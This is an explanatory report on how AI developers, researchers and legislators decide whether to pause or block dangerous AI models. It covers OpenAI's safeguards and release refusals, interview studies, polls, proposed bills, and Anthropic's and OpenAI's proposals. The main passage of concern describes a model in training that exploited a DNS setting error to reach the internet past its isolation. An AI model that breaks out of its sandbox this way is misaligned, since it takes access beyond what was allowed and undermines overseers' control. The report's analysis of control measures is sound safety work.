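OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research it has little evidence about a model's behaviour, so it depends on isolation and monitoring and gives models in training no live access to the internet. Once employees or customers use the model, isolation would make it much less useful, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on limits to what the model can access. Each review is therefore something like a conditional pass with its own required controls.

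According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, and a system called Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

Another incident had already tested the August requirements on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run. A research model in training exploited an error in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

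Network isolation was one of the main requirements OpenAI had announced in August, so the incident is evidence that at least one of the new controls was inadequate or badly applied. But the company says its monitor detected the breach, and it stopped much more work than it had on 7 August. Reviewers who can't be confident in any one safeguard have good reason to require several that fail in different ways.

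OpenAI's procedure still leaves much to the company's judgement. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions to move to the next stage, and the company doesn't give numerical pass marks for them. The procedure also has no equivalent of the screening stage, in which someone could refuse to train a certain kind of model at all. The reviews deal with whether OpenAI has made a model safe enough to go further.

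### Discipline or a moving line

On a favourable reading, OpenAI's controls worked largely as designed. The company looked for a dangerous ability, announced the result within a day, stopped work that lacked adequate protection, and accepted delay and extra computing costs. It released Astra with its most dangerous functions restricted, then refused to release GPT-6.1. Writing the detailed requirements late also helped, because OpenAI had learned from the Hugging Face incident that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone. A standard written in 2025 might have lacked that lesson.

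On the less favourable reading, OpenAI moved its stop line when it reached it. It had promised to halt but let some of the work continue, and it released the model before finishing the framework revision it had expected to complete first. OpenAI itself wrote the requirements, decided that Astra met them and stood to profit from the result, which is the kind of pressure that Koessler and colleagues warned about.

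David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework during more than three years at OpenAI. In an article described in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he argues that the company takes too little care as it hurries between launches, and that releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge is no longer good enough. He wants developers to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both can be true, since a company can stop after each accident and still take too many risks between them.

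The evidence supports the favourable reading more strongly for release than for development. OpenAI refused to release a finished model that failed its tests, which is hard to explain if the tests were only for show. But it never fully stopped developing Astra, and it restarted the largest run without a published standard. The definition of Critical is one point in the company's favour. If OpenAI had kept the 2023 wording about all software projects, it could more easily have argued that these models weren't Critical, because the security firm Irregular found that no model in its tests could break into a fully protected target, and Infobae reports that even GPT-6.2 did not solve the 15 hardest challenges.

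A company that wanted to rule out the less favourable reading could set its pass marks before it has a model to judge and give a dated copy to someone outside the company. For the flaw-finding agent, the committee might record in advance that the project ends if an outside team gets an attack file off the isolated network within two weeks. If the team succeeded and the committee then allowed three more weeks of repairs and another test, the dated copy would show that the committee had changed the rule.

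### How much self-reported cases can prove

Astra is a counterexample to the claim that a leading developer will never slow down for safety, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the claim that a conditional pass always ends in approval. The Hugging Face incident shows that testing can do harm even when the model is unreleased.

These cases don't show how often OpenAI's reviews work. Nobody outside the company knows how many models passed a review that they should have failed, or how many projects it dropped before naming them. The company also decides much of what the public hears. In September it disclosed six more safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In November California sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one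 of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state has yet to prove this, and it may be counting events that OpenAI would classify differently. Still, a failure rate calculated from the published incidents could be wrong by a large factor.

A few months without a catastrophe also cannot establish whether releasing Astra was safe. If catastrophes occurred at random at a constant rate and there were none in the first three months, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound at three per quarter, or twelve a year. Nobody believes that the rate is anywhere near twelve, but the reasons for thinking so come almost entirely from knowledge of the safeguards and the attackers.

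Better evidence may come from outside assessors. In November OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models, data and staff. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of work that nobody outside could check in August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for evaluators, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of that. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect what they can judge.

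## What researchers, companies and legislators propose

The developers in these cases set their own limits for when to stop and decided when they had reached them. By December 2026, legislators, campaigners and some of the developers had proposed rules that would give part of that decision to a government or a court, or base it on a shared industry standard. Researchers who build AI systems disagree about whether fixed limits are a good idea.

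### Interviews with AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that could automate AI research. The fear is that such a system would design a better successor, which would design a better one still (recursive self-improvement), until people could no longer follow what was happening.

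The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good response.

The interviewers defined a red line loosely, as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if someone crosses it. That response could be a ban, an inspection or stricter safeguards. The interviewers gave some participants an example from a statement that scientists agreed in Beijing, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". Although people call this a red line, it is a controls requirement, since the work may go ahead once a person approves it.

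Both supporters and sceptics saw problems with definition, enforcement and timing. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to apply, but the more precise it is, the less closely it matches the danger people worry about. A limit on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger, but it is hard to measure whether a system has crossed it.

One company researcher expected that checking whether developers obeyed the rules would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would take authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. A limit could block useful work if it comes too early and is no help if it comes too late. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to Kaplow's view of rules as crude but predictable.

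These problems are smaller for a company's screening committee than for a government. The committee can inspect its own company's projects without spying on anyone, and it can revise a bad rule at its next meeting, but it still has to define what it is refusing.

Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred this to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. Reports would help a government notice a dangerous project, but somebody would still have to decide whether to stop it. Reports would matter most for models that are never released to the public. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover those models.

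Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they did not choose at random, and about one in seven took part. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but they don't reliably indicate how many researchers hold each view. They also predate the Hugging Face incident and the pauses at OpenAI, which may have changed some minds.

### Public opinion

Americans have strongly supported restrictions in polls, though their answers depend on the choices that pollsters offer. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

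For a screening committee, the 64% combines people who would approve a project only after proof of safety with people who would always refuse it. The first group may be closer to the second than they realise, because researchers have no accepted way to prove that such a system is safe.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, asked 3,128 US adults whether they favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. The question did not include a ban as an option. Of the respondents, 80% favoured keeping rules and 9% favoured faster development.

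The midterm elections of November 2026 are even harder to interpret. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the view that voters showed they were "unhappy about AI", but they could have been complaining about jobs or data centres as much as dangerous models. Legislators can learn from this kind of public opinion that voters would tolerate some delay, but not whether a particular safeguard will work.

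### Proposals for bans

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them robustly. It leaves governments to choose the lines. Its organisers' examples include a ban on the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

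Reaching such an agreement would be difficult. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, a British policy institute, that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. They think countries can close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for a treaty.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, or AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause development of the broader category of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware.

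### Proposals for government power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes both this bill and a separate one on catastrophic risks, drafted by three senators including the Republican majority leader, John Thune.

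Anthropic circulated a narrower draft in October 2026. It would let the government stop the release or use of a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators from a register kept by the Commerce Department would examine the developers. The developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other department, agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

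This would probably have made it harder for the government to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it did without first convincing a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. A court hearing protects developers from arbitrary decisions, one of De Mooy's concerns. But Anthropic developed both models, so it has an obvious interest in the change.

An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the draft represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June. As The Decoder describes it, the framework goes further than the draft: it would require testing by qualified third parties and let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose "unacceptable risk". That standard could cover risks that are not yet imminent.

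None of these proposals was close to becoming law by the end of November. Stanton describes federal legislation as largely stalled, but Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends that month, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto any bill the Democrats pass.

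### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive set out what he wants in a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for companies whose models are at or near the most advanced level. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, gives the details:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks of a new model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
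- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Through a defined procedure, the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- **A waiting period.** Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
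- **Safety standards tied to capability.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

The last principle requires controls and allows a project to be refused if it lacks them. The principle can apply to training, so it could stop a model before there was a finished copy to steal.

The waiting period limits how quickly one model can help build the next. With a 90-day wait, this can happen at most about four times a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait allows about six times a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. If each generation would take six months anyway, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about half, and a 14-day wait by only 8%. The limit therefore matters most when self-improvement is already very fast. Companies can still use older models for research during the wait.

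Anthropic is trying the 14-day version voluntarily. It has also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

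This is a real cost for a company whose shares, listed in November, had already fallen below the offer price. The number of fixes suggests the time was useful, although many of the 18,000 issues could be trivial. But Anthropic has promised to delay only one training run, and it will judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to begin.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, written with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve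 human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If a model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

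A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because a developer can track it continuously during training.

Perplexity would be hard to use as a common limit, however. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

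The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI also expects that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, so they would be closer to what Kaplow calls standards than to what he calls rules.

The table compares the six proposals.

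| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Stage | Refusal or controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call | Red lines still to be agreed | Governments, by treaty | Depends on the line | Refusal |
| Casar–Sanders bill | AI beyond human intellectual abilities; for now, advanced AI generally | Congress | Development | Permanent ban and temporary pause |
| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | The government | Deployment | Power to halt |
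| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Mainly release and use | Emergency suspension |
| Amodei's principles | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safeguards | Government authorities | Training, internal use and release | Controls, with power to refuse |
| OpenAI's proposal | A series of capability thresholds | Not specified | Before passing each threshold | Controls, under a limit that can rise |

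Researchers, legislators and even the companies accept that some systems should not go ahead without adequate safeguards. They disagree about how early someone should be able to stop a project, how much evidence that person should need, and whether any kind of system should be permanently forbidden.

### Objections to a ban

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. He adds that carefully built systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

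The argument about authoritarian states is mainly an objection to one country stopping alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries. If not, his case depends on the benefits and on his belief that safe development is possible, which thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain in his essay.

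Amodei's plan also weakens the objection somewhat. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. He expects this to preserve the American lead and let companies be more careful. If the measures worked, they would allow time for a pause as well as a slowdown, though a long pause would use up the lead sooner. President Trump instead uses the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules.

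A joint pause would still need verification. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei warned in his September essay that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about red lines. One also thought that any fixed threshold might look "pretty silly" later, because AI could pass it without much happening. Miotti's cap on computing power is one such threshold.

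The objection about defensive uses depends on what the ban covers. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's tools for finding software flaws legal. A pause on advanced AI could prevent companies from building better tools while criminals kept using the ones they already had.

### Objections to controls

Critics on the other side think Amodei's controls would allow most of the danger to continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. He considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous self-improvement takes six more generations of models, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months,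 enough time for a good deal of research but not obviously enough to solve the problem.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also thinks the proposed waits are too short. In comments that Common Dreams reproduces, he says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to regulating models case by case. They argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If reviewers can't tell safe models from dangerous ones, stricter wording won't help them, and refusal is the only reliable control. The argument is strongest for systems far beyond current ones. Tests find some dangers in present models, as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows.

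Other critics are more concerned about who writes the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone and wants legislation for that reason, but companies can influence legislation too.

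Anthropic's October draft partly supports this criticism. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's principles but says that the draft is the only federal bill the company has supported and that it contained none of them. The draft does differ considerably from the principles. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, while the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. He would let authorities act against unacceptable risks, while the draft would let them act only when a catastrophe is imminent. The company's lobbying is a reason to doubt that a law based on the principles would reach Congress intact, though it doesn't make the principles wrong.

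Companies could also comply with a law on paper only. thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but expects that a developer acting in bad faith could satisfy the law with a report that reveals little. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's AI law and another that it actually works from. Independent auditors might help if they had the power to reject a report.

### The flaw-finding agent under each proposal

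The result for the flaw-finding agent depends partly on who builds it. Suppose first that a small company adapts an existing model. Amodei's principles apply only to companies with models at or near the most advanced level, so they would probably not cover this company, although they would cover the developer of the underlying model. OpenAI's thresholds would probably not stop the project either. Training a model to attack software does not necessarily make it better at predicting ordinary text, so the agent could become much more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed.

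If a leading developer trained the agent from scratch, Amodei's principles would require a risk assessment before training began. The authorities could allow the training but block the agent's use on real software until the developer had proved its containment, or they could stop the training if the safeguards were inadequate. This is close to a conditional pass. The waiting period would matter only if the developer also used the agent to improve its next model.

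Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could halt the agent's deployment if it judged the agent dangerous. But if "deployment" didn't include a company running the agent on its own network, the company could build up a large stock of working attacks without deploying anything in the legal sense.

Anthropic's draft would probably let the project continue until something had gone badly wrong. In the earlier example, the yearly risk of a deadly theft is 1 in 2,000, which is intolerable by the Canvey Island standard, but few judges would call it imminent. The threat might become imminent once a thief had the attack, but suspending the agent then would not recover the attack. The draft also allows 72 hours for reporting, while malicious software can spread around the world in a day.

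The permanent ban in the Casar–Sanders bill would not apply to an agent that is very good at finding software flaws, because such an agent does not surpass people intellectually in general. The temporary pause might well apply, depending on how the law defined advanced AI. The pause would keep anyone from stealing attacks the agent would have written, but the flaws it would have found would stay open until someone else found them.

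Under a treaty based on the Global Call's example, the company could run the agent on a closed network but not release it without controls. Publishing the model for anyone to download would break the treaty, even if every buyer of the company's security services was honest.

Only the Casar–Sanders pause and Amodei's principles could clearly stop the work before training, and Amodei's would do so only for a leading developer. Under the other proposals, the company's own screening committee would still mostly decide whether to start.
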